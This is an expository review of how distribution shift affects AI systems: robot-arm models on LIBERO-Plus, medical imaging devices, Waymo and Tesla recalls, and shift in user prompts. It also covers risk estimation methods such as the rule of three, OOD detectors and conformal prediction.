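Developers of most VLA models for robot arms report scores on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for tiny changes in where objects start. A model can therefore score above 90% by memorizing movements.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven features of these tasks. The table gives success rates for two models that did very well on the original tasks, and for the second model after further training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations:

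| Change | π0 (originally 94.2%) | OpenVLA-OFT (originally 97.6%) | OpenVLA-OFT after varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% |

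Moving the camera or the arm reduced performance far more than changing the lighting or the background. Either move changes the relationship between the camera image and the movement the arm needs to make. Some of the camera changes were large, placing it up to twice as far from the scene as it was originally, so these figures don't measure the effect of just knocking the camera.

A second camera on the robot's wrist helped considerably when the main camera moved. In an earlier round of tests, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with the wrist camera succeeded 59.7% of the time after such a move, compared with 16.8% for a version without it.

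Changes that occur together can do more harm than their separate effects suggest. If one change leaves 80% of the original success rate and another leaves 70%, the two together would leave 56% if their effects were independent. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and found that the combined result was consistently worse than this calculation predicts. An approver therefore can't assume that a robot that passes separate tests in a dim warehouse and with a moved camera will cope with both at once.

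Newer models have fixed only some of these weaknesses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success after a change in starting pose, but 60.9% after a camera change and 58.4% after a layout change. A model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to the current scene instead of in fixed coordinates. It reached 69.7% after a camera change and 82.1% after a layout change, but only 66.0% after a change in starting pose. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost less than two points when lighting, background or noise changed, but fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved.

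### Whether robots follow the instruction

The models in LIBERO-Plus seemed fairly robust to reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate barely changed on one group of tasks and fell significantly only on the group with long sequences of actions. When the researchers then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object.

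Zhou and colleagues observed similar behaviour in a robot told to pick up salad dressing. It made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with random letters, and when they removed the bottle, it reached for the spot where the bottle usually stood. OpenVLA and π0 always failed when the researchers moved objects more than 0.2 units in the simulator, while the newer π0.5 still sometimes succeeded at up to about 0.4 units.

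Stable performance under reworded instructions can therefore be a bad sign. An approver should also ask for tests in which the correct action changes with the instruction. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) includes ordinary paraphrases, instructions from other tasks, random words and no instruction at all.

### What broader training repaired

Training on the varied demonstrations in LIBERO-Plus raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 37 points after camera changes, but by only about 9 points after changes in starting pose. The same automated process produced the new training data and the test, so the test conditions were no longer very unfamiliar. As with CLIP and sketches, this is good evidence that training on a kind of change helps a model handle it, but weak evidence about changes the training data doesn't cover.

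Researchers disagree about what else makes a robot model robust. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports good results on LIBERO-Plus without varied training data and credits a strong underlying VLM. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* instead attributes robustness to how the VLM's output reaches the part of the model that controls movement. Both could matter, but neither explains why a model would handle changes in lighting but fail when the camera moves.

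*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models under changes to the robot's own hardware, such as worn gripper pads and a different control rate. Training on visual changes didn't help with faults that left the camera images unchanged. A warehouse would need to test for these faults separately, since they are likely to develop as the robot ages.

### Whether simulated results predict real ones

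Simulator tests may understate a model's real-world performance if the simulated images differ too much from the real ones it was trained on. They may also overstate it if the simulator leaves out slippery objects, worn parts or unpredictable people. Gerstenecker and colleagues present Fail2Drive as a controlled way to compare models and don't argue that its results transfer directly to real roads.

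Guo and Song repeated their main test on real recordings made at night and in rain, which provides a limited check. At night, collisions were more common when the dirt covered the hazard than when it was elsewhere, by 4.4 points for AutoVLA and 9.0 for Qwen-Drive. This supports the finding that hiding the hazard matters in real darkness, but the dirt was still artificial and the test was still open-loop.

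A developer couldn't use the artificial rain results to predict collision rates in the recordings of real rain. Artificial rain raised AutoVLA's collision rate by only 0.4 percentage points, but its rate was 35.5% in real rain, compared with 15.7% in real daytime scenes. Qwen-Drive's rate was lower in real rain (1.1%) than in real daytime scenes (3.5%). The rainy recordings contain different traffic and cover fewer than 200 scenes, so rain may not explain either difference.

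A more convincing check would run the same models on matched tasks in the simulator and in reality, then compare both the success rates and the drop after each change. Suppose moving the camera cuts a robot's success rate from 95% to 60% in the simulator and from 85% to 50% on a real arm. The simulator overstates success by 10 points both before and after the move but predicts the drop correctly, so it would help decide which changes to test physically. This comparison still takes many trials, because if the real arm succeeds in 50 out of 100 attempts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 40% to 60%.

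Some simulated failures need less real-world checking than others. A simulated success rate of 60% depends on friction, lighting and camera placement, which the simulator may get wrong. But if a robot carries out the same task when its instruction is replaced with random letters, it is ignoring the instruction, and better graphics probably wouldn't fix that. A developer can check for this fault on a real arm in an afternoon.

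## Records from systems in use

Patients, passengers and other users can bring a system situations that even a good simulator lacks because no one thought to include them. The system's records can show how common each kind of input is and how the mix changes over months. They can also show how people respond when the system is wrong, which is hard to stage convincingly in a test.

### What the records leave out

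A benchmark comes with correct answers, but a hospital often learns them only for some patients. Suppose it uses a detector on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The detector flags 150 patients, and follow-up scans confirm the disease in 80 of them. The hospital can calculate that 53% of the flagged patients had the disease, but it doesn't know that the detector missed 20 cases, because nobody scanned the 850 patients the detector cleared.

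The hospital could scan a random sample of the cleared patients. If it scanned 85 and found two with the disease, the 95% Wilson interval for the total number of missed cases would be about 6 to 70. The detector's true detection rate could then be from about 53% to 93%.

Counting alarms takes less work, but the counts are harder to interpret. If the share of patients flagged rises from 15% to 20% over a year, the cause could be a new scanner, older patients or a real increase in the disease.

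Failures can also go unreported, and a count of the reported ones is hard to interpret without knowing how many chances the system had to fail. Ten missed fractures would be alarming among 50 patients with fractures, but much less so among 5,000.

### Evidence from hospitals

Pooled records can hide a model's faults, as they did with the 2018 pneumonia model that relied on the hospital of origin. Zech and colleagues trained one version on data from both hospitals. Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.805 at Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 at the NIH alone. Anyone monitoring only the pooled score would have thought the model much better than it was at either hospital.

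The networks could also identify the department within a hospital, and departments can have very different rates of disease. A hospital might therefore cause a shift just by moving a portable X-ray machine from the wards to the emergency department.

A fall in performance can take a long time to confirm when the disease is rare. Only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays in the Indiana data showed pneumonia. The model trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.756 on the Indiana data, compared with 0.802 on X-rays from Mount Sinai. The confidence interval for Indiana ran from 0.674 to 0.838, so the difference could have been chance. Zech and colleagues used stored X-rays and a simulated screening task, so they couldn't test whether doctors would have caught the model's mistakes.

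More recently, Basar and colleagues (2026) externally validated a commercial product, meaning they tested it on data from places that supplied none of its training data. They also found large differences between hospitals. But comparing hospitals doesn't show whether performance at any one of them is getting worse. To measure that, a hospital would have to periodically test the same version at the same threshold on new patients with confirmed diagnoses.

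Evidence about the effect on patients is much scarcer. Lunde (2026) reviewed the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by 5 December 2025, searching a trial registry and a database of medical papers for each:

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
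| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes, such as death or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

A prospective trial enrols patients and then follows them, so it can record how doctors act on the output. Most of the studies in Lunde's review were observational, with small groups of similar patients. Lunde attributes the lack of trials partly to an approval route that lets a developer compare a new device with one already on the market, and partly to weak financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals.

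Most of these devices do one narrow task, such as flagging a possible bleed on a brain scan, and are not general multimodal models. The figures are therefore weak evidence about VLMs that answer free-form questions. A device without a trial may still have good accuracy studies, and a search of this kind can miss a trial whose registration doesn't name the product, so the absence of a trial isn't evidence that a device fails. The review does show that for nearly all of these devices, an approver has no patient-outcome data to compare with the laboratory results.

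### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Driving leaves more visible records, because police issue citations and many buses carry cameras. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing. The car then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and past the extended stop arm.

The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation the next month. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only this incident, which the agency had learned about from the media. Investigators thought there had probably been similar incidents, because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were driving about two million more each week.

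In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, Waymo explained that its cars drove past school buses because of a software change, not because they failed to recognize the buses. The software already had features for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how it predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could treat a car that had correctly slowed or stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive it on to clear the way.

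According to this account, an update caused the fault, rather than an unfamiliar input. Safety results for the previous release would have been accurate but would not have shown whether the new one was safe.

Counts of these failures differ by source, partly because a bus camera can record a violation for which nobody issues a citation. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents, according to an email to Waymo from Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations. Education Week (2026) reported that the district's count, based on video from cameras on the buses, was 23 by January.

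Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week, so the 12 citations came from about 14 million miles of driving, or less than one per million miles. That rate is hard to interpret, because on most of those miles there was no stopped school bus. A more useful denominator would be the number of times a Waymo car encountered a school bus with its lights flashing.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's statement that its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Checking this fairly would require comparing violations per school bus encounter for Waymo's cars and human drivers on the same kinds of road.

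### Whether the update fixed the problem

Waymo installed the update across its fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025. The Austin district complained that five violations happened after a letter from Waymo dated 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, so the five violations are weak evidence about whether it worked.

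Later incidents can't have that explanation. One occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

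The software stopped and asked a person, as many people would want an uncertain system to do. The person was wrong, so stopping prevented nothing. In a test of the model alone, the stop would have counted as a success.

Five human drivers passed the same bus. That makes Waymo's comparison with human drivers more plausible, but one incident can't establish either group's rate.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the update had worked. The agency found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Both statements can be true, since the later incidents may have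 happened before March or drawn no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run.

### Floods, roadworks and glare

Other incidents are closer to the unusual scenes in laboratory tests. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio (The Next Web, 2026) reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in.

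As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) of its 3,791 vehicles, the stated conditions within which they are meant to work. It stopped the cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This is a sensible precaution, but a later year without flood incidents would not show that the cars had learned to handle floods, because they would have avoided them.

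Failure to recognize a scene seems to have played a larger part in a recall over motorway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs they hadn't recognized, and others in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the Bay Area cars entered the lanes because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone.

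The incidents in these 13 entries happened on only three days: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars running the same software can all make the same mistake when they meet the same scene, so the entries amount to far fewer than 13 independent observations. A fleet can also go a long time without an incident and then have several in one night.

The clearest case of poor input involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. NHTSA began investigating it in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), investigators had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes they reviewed, FSD didn't detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or didn't warn the driver, until immediately before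 the crash. In some, it had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla estimated that a later update to the part of FSD that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also told investigators that limits in its data had prevented it from searching consistently for such crashes, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. The agency has since widened the investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles and plans to analyse six more incidents.

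In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode and the distances at which its system can detect objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency could use total mileage to calculate a crash rate for FSD as a whole, but a rate for driving in glare would also require the number of miles driven in glare.

The agency describes glare as relatively common, so Tesla's training data may contain plenty of it, and glare may not be out of distribution. If sunlight washes out the image, the information is missing no matter how many similar images the model has trained on. More training might still teach the system to detect when the image is unusable, and a second kind of sensor might supply the missing information. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and investigators have asked about an internal document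 titled "Radar Saves Us".

The incidents differ in whether the system recognized the scene at all:

| Incident | Did the system recognize the scene? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes, according to Waymo | An update made the car think it was blocking the bus |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | It suspected a school bus and asked | A remote worker gave the wrong answer |
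| Flooded road | Yes | The car slowed instead of stopping |
| Closed ramps, Phoenix | No | The car missed the closure signs |
| Closed lanes, Bay Area | Unclear | Wrong priorities, failure to recognize the zone, or both |
| Glare and dust, Tesla | Not at all, or too late | The driver got little or no warning |

Unfamiliar input is a plausible cause of the construction-zone entries, but even there, confirming it would require searching Waymo's training data for similar signs and cones. The explanations in the recall reports also come from Waymo, which knows its software best but has an interest in how the public sees the fault.

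### Changes in what users ask

For general assistants, the best measurements of distribution shift during use concern text. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses WildChat, a public collection of a million real requests sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. It sorts the English requests by date, type of user and place.

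They then fine-tuned pairs of small open language models. One model in each pair trained on requests from one period, group or place. The other, called the oracle, trained on requests from the target setting, such as a later month or a different city. Both answered the same 100 requests from the target setting, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The results cover 192 combinations of training data and target, averaged over three base models:

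| Target setting | Similarity of requests | Shifted model loses | Shifted model wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later month | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| A different type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| A different place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The similarity score, MAUVE, compares numerical representations of the requests and ranges from 0 to 1. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96, so all three kinds of shift were real.

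Seegmiller and Preum summarize the results as a "73% average loss", meaning that the shifted model lost 73% of comparisons on average, not that its accuracy fell by 73%. Ties were common enough for later months that two equally good models would each lose about 41% of the time, so the shifted model's 44% loss rate for those months is a small disadvantage.

The losses for different users and places are much larger, but how similar the requests were doesn't explain them. Requests from different types of user were more alike than requests from different months, yet the shifted model did far worse. One possible reason is that the oracle for a later month also trained on the earlier months, so the two models shared much of their data. Another is that heavy users often repeat a template, so although Seegmiller and Preum kept the test requests out of the oracle's training data, near-copies could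 have remained and given it an advantage. Language may also matter, since one of their example requests from Paris is in French despite the restriction to English.

The experiment measures how well small, newly fine-tuned models transfer to new users. A large assistant with much broader training could lose less performance. The finding that requests change over time applies more widely. In a small sample that the researchers read, later requests tended to be longer and to give more detailed instructions about format.

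To do the same for images, a developer would have to keep a random sample of the images users submit, each with its question, date, region and device type. Photographs can reveal faces, homes and medical conditions, so the developer would need users' consent and would have to store the sample carefully. The developer would then compare the images, the questions and the image-question pairs across months. Checking the pairs matters because people might start asking for medical advice about the kind of skin photographs they used to submit for cosmetic tips, and the images alone would barely change.

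A similarity score for images would also need testing against the model's actual errors. The score might change sharply when users switch to a new phone camera, even if the answers are unaffected, and barely change when a small difference in the images does affect them. People would have to label a random sample from each month, and the developer would have to run the same model version on every sample. Otherwise, a model update could hide the effect of a change in the inputs or be mistaken for it.

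### Where use and laboratory tests agree and clash

The Tesla crashes fit a laboratory finding by Mammen and colleagues that glare reduced one VLM's accuracy without a matching drop in its confidence. In both cases, poor visibility was more dangerous because the system gave little sign that visibility was poor. The flooded road incident fits Fail2Drive's finding that better perception alone wouldn't prevent every failure.

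These comparisons are rough. The recall reports don't describe the models in Waymo's cars, which may be quite different from the research models tested in simulators, so a difference in results could be due to the system as much as the setting.

Laboratory tests and records from use differ most clearly on what causes failures. Laboratory tests of robustness mostly change the image or the scene and keep everything else fixed. In the school-bus cases, the software had changed, and later a person gave the wrong answer, so testing with artificial fog would not have revealed either problem.

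Records from use also cover far more driving than tests do. Bench2Drive's 220 routes total about 20 miles, while the 12 citations were spread over roughly 14 million miles. A test of ordinary driving would almost never encounter a fault that rare, but a test of only stopped school buses might find it in an hour. Laboratory tests are also better at revealing why a model gives an answer. A hospital's records would rarely show that a model keeps reporting a lesion after someone erases it from the image, because they count an answer as correct even when it is right for the wrong reason.

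A developer can combine the two by turning each incident into a test. Before sending an update to its cars, Waymo could run the old and new releases through the same several hundred recorded or simulated encounters with school buses. The comparison would be paired, so it would be sensitive enough to detect a new release that drove past even ten more buses than the old one.

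## From test results to an estimate of risk

A paired test of two software releases can show which one drives past more stopped school buses. Estimating how much harm either release would do in a year also requires knowing how often the cars meet a stopped bus and what happens when they fail to stop for it.

### Adding up the risk

To estimate the harm, an assessor divides the expected inputs into conditions, such as familiar and unfamiliar X-rays, and calculates

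expected harm = N × Σ_c (f_c × e_c × u_c × h_c).

N is the number of inputs in a year. For each condition c, f_c is its share of the inputs, e_c is how often the model errs in it, u_c is the share of those errors that nobody catches, and h_c is the average harm from an uncaught error.

Suppose a hospital takes 2,000 X-rays a year that show a certain finding, and a model misses the finding in 5% of familiar X-rays and 25% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of the X-rays are unfamiliar, the model misses 95 findings in familiar X-rays and 25 in unfamiliar ones, or 120 in total. At a new site with the same number of X-rays, 40% of them unfamiliar, it misses 60 and 200, or 260 in total. The model's error rate on each type of X-ray is the same at both sites, so the increase comes entirely from the larger share of unfamiliar X-rays.

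If a later check catches half of the misses and one in ten of the rest leads to serious harm, 6 patients a year suffer serious harm at the first site and 13 at the second. These rates can also vary by condition. If the unfamiliar films come mostly from bedside machines, the patients may be sicker. If one in five uncaught misses on those films leads to serious harm, the figure for the second site rises from 13 to 23.

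Now suppose that software at the new site recognizes 80% of the unfamiliar films and sends them to a radiologist instead. The model's misses fall to 100, of which 40 are in unfamiliar films that the software fails to recognize. At a miss rate of 10%, the radiologist would miss another 64, for a total of 164. The figure of 40 is right only if the model does equally well on the unfamiliar films the software recognizes and those it doesn't. If the model misses half of the findings in the films the software doesn't recognize, the 40 becomes 80.

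Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) multiplies the probability of each hazardous event by its severity and adds up the results. These events include both failing to act on a hazard and acting when there is none. In a hospital, a false alarm takes up a radiologist's time and may delay other patients.

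The sum is unreliable if the records don't separate these errors. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a hypothetical safety monitor that makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, two missed hazards and two needless interventions. A log that lists only "four failures" doesn't show how many were missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad show that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. The errors are also hard to label, because a safe outcome after the car brakes doesn't show that it needed to brake.

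The probabilities in the sum mean something different for AI than for hardware. A hardware part fails at random, at a rate engineers can measure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) points out that software failures are systematic. Design faults cause them, and they recur whenever the same circumstances do. Much of the randomness therefore lies in which inputs the system receives.

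### What a test without failures shows

Serious failures may be so rare that a test finds none. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% confidence limit:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a complication that hasn't occurred in 300 operations could still have a true rate as high as 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, because a series without complications doesn't mean that the risk is zero.

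If a model handles 3,000 random cases without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1% across the whole mix of cases. But a condition that makes up 1% of the mix contributes only about 30 cases, so the limit for that condition is about 10%. Lowering it to 0.1% by random sampling would take about 300,000 cases. A tester who deliberately collected 3,000 cases of the condition could reach the same limit with a hundredth of the labelling.

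That requires knowing the condition exists. If a condition occurs in one case in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 cases has a 5% chance of including no examples of it.

### The driving-miles argument

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, is the classic application of this reasoning. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate of driverless cars is no higher, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

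The distance grows if the developer wants a precise estimate, or wants to show that the cars are better than people:

| Goal | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

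Detecting a 5% reduction in the death rate would take 215 billion miles of test driving. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish safety before release, and that developers also need other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies.

Fleets have since become large enough to test part of this argument. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, which it says is still too few for a statistically significant finding on fatal crashes. But it also reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers, about 3 instead of 58. The argument still holds for deaths alone, but it is much less of an obstacle for serious injuries, because they are more common and a 95% reduction is far easier to detect than a 20% one.

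These miles are evidence about the conditions in which the cars drove. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. The total combines many software releases because splitting it by release would weaken the statistics. If an update introduces a new fault, as Waymo's did with school buses, only the miles driven since its release are direct evidence about that update.

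*Driving to Safety* treats road miles as the only evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) argues that an assessor should also count what was known before the driving began. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a few beliefs that earlier evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the car meets a safety target. It then finds the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the driving record. In one example, this reduces the number of miles needed without a death from 275 million to 69 million. In a scenario with 43 deaths, however, the method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods.

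This reduction in required testing is only as reliable as the earlier evidence. One of the researchers behind this approach wrote in a 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that most established ways of gaining such confidence can't be used with machine learning. If the earlier tests left out snow, high confidence based on them shouldn't reduce the number of snowy miles required.

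### Estimating the share of unfamiliar inputs during use

In the X-ray example, the number of misses depended heavily on the share of unfamiliar films, which can change after approval. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) continuously estimates the share of unfamiliar inputs with an OOD detector, software that flags inputs unlike the training data. Some detectors use the model's confidence, and others measure how far an input's features are from those of the nearest training example.

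The method arranges the calculation as a binary tree. An input is either ID or OOD, and in each case the model's answer is either right or wrong. Adding the two branches that end in a right answer gives

P(correct) = P(ID) × P(correct | ID) + P(OOD) × P(correct | OOD).

The developer measures the two accuracies in advance on labelled data. During use, the detector provides an estimate of P(OOD) without any labels. The share of inputs it flags, t, needs correcting because detectors make mistakes:

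P(OOD) = (t − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1),

where TPR is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags and TNR is the share of ID inputs that it leaves alone. Suppose TPR is 80% and TNR is 90%. If the detector flags 38% of films, the corrected estimate is 40%. If it flags 13.5%, the corrected estimate is only 5%, since most of those flags are false alarms.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested the method on five image datasets by simulating streams with different shares of OOD images. Its accuracy estimates were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points. The usual alternative is to assume that ID accuracy applies everywhere. On wildlife photographs, the model scored 87% on held-out ID images and 31% on OOD ones, so this assumption would overstate accuracy by more than 50 points if every image were OOD. When OOD images were rare, the method generally did no better than the assumption.

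Even with a perfect detector, the developer needs labelled OOD data similar to the data the model will receive in use. A model that outlines polyps succeeded on 71% and 74% of images in two outside collections but on only 33% in a third. A developer who measured OOD accuracy on the first two collections would overestimate it by about 40 percentage points for images like those in the third.

The detectors were inconsistent. One had a balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and TNR) of 90% on one set of everyday images but 52% on another, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the tests used batches that were entirely ID or entirely OOD, and errors were much larger when batches were mixed.

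The same tree can estimate costs. For the polyp model, the team used illustrative costs based on US figures: $635 for a correct detection, $6,735 for a missed polyp and about $1,925 for a doctor's review of a case. Without a detector, using the model became more expensive than having a doctor review every case once about 40% of images were OOD. With a detector that referred cases to a doctor, this happened at about 90%. But the method substantially underestimated the cost of the system without a detector when OOD images were common, which is when an underestimate is most harmful.

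All five datasets contain only images. For systems with several kinds of input, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest a separate tree for each kind. But separate detectors for X-rays and doctors' notes would miss a change in the relationship between the two, and no input detector can catch concept shift.

Detection rates can vary with the type of shift. In a test on robot models, the detector in *VLA-Scope* (2026) flagged every case with a moved camera but only 61% of those with a changed object layout. The system predicts the risk of failure only for flagged cases, so 45 attempts that eventually failed got no risk score. The detector had trained on examples of OOD inputs, and its AUC was 0.945, compared with 0.818 for a simpler detector that used only ID data. A shift not included in the training could therefore be harder to detect.

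*Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (2023) argues that good scores aren't enough to support a safety claim. Many detectors are learned models too, and there is no precise definition of how different an input must be to count as OOD.

### Abstention under shift

A model can also abstain when its confidence is low. For example, a hospital might send a radiologist the 10% of X-rays on which the model is least confident. This helps if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

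That tendency can disappear under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite and other geographic images under increasingly severe changes, such as cloud and motion blur. When the images were clean, abstaining on the 10% that a model was least confident about improved its accuracy on the rest. The gain fell to zero as the changes became more severe, and turned negative for the most overconfident models. A gain of zero means the hospital would do just as well by choosing at random which X-rays to refer. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found a similar decline in experiments that included tissue slides from a different hospital system.

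A model's confidence may not fall enough when information is missing. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Gemini's confidence changed only modestly when it received a third as many frames of each video. A test of abstention for a multimodal model should therefore include damaged and conflicting inputs. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) uses all eight combinations of intact and corrupted inputs across three modalities, and people judge whether the remaining evidence is enough to answer each question.

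### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee on how often the list contains the right answer. A common version works as follows:

1. Run the model on n labelled calibration cases. Score each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
2. Sort the scores. For a 90% guarantee, take the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
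3. For a new case, list every answer whose score is no higher than that cutoff.

With 99 calibration cases, the cutoff is the 90th lowest score. If the cutoff is 0.7, the list for a new X-ray contains every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. The hospital can act on the diagnosis when the list contains only one, and send all other X-rays to a radiologist.

The guarantee holds for any model, though a poor model's lists will tend to be long. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their joint probabilities. A new scanner or a different rate of disease can break this assumption. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee held on familiar tissue slides but failed when the slides came from a different source or the mix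 of diagnoses changed.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested conformal prediction on tables of COVID-19 data. The target was 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the lists of possible answers should contain the right one. Coverage ranged from 84% to 100% on validation data, but from 12% to 100% at test time. An adaptive version restored average coverage under severe shift, but its lists were much less informative.

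Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average over all cases. In an example from *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026), coverage was 96.4% overall but 77.0% for actinic keratosis, a skin condition that can become cancerous. Average coverage, like average accuracy, therefore depends on the mix of patients.

A hospital can restore the guarantee by recalibrating on a representative set of its own labelled cases. The new guarantee holds only while the hospital's patients and equipment stay similar to those in that set, so someone has to decide when to recalibrate again.

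### Choosing what to test

The risk calculation can help a tester decide which cases to label next. Suppose that at the new site, the confidence interval for the miss rate is 4–6% on familiar films and 15–35% on unfamiliar ones. The expected number of misses is 48 to 72 on the 1,200 familiar films and 120 to 280 on the 800 unfamiliar ones. Labelling more unfamiliar films would therefore narrow the range for total misses much more than labelling more familiar ones.

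The tester also has to decide which kinds of unfamiliar input to include. Xian and colleagues propose a robustness specification, a list of priorities for one task. Each priority links a way that inputs can degrade in practice to the measure of performance that needs protecting. Their example for a VLM that drafts MRI reports includes:

- scanners from the four largest vendors
- differences in contrast, cropping and resolution
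- common imaging artefacts, where the model may refuse if quality is too low
- conversations of up to 15 turns that compare up to five images
- typos, off-topic requests and images that aren't MRI scans.

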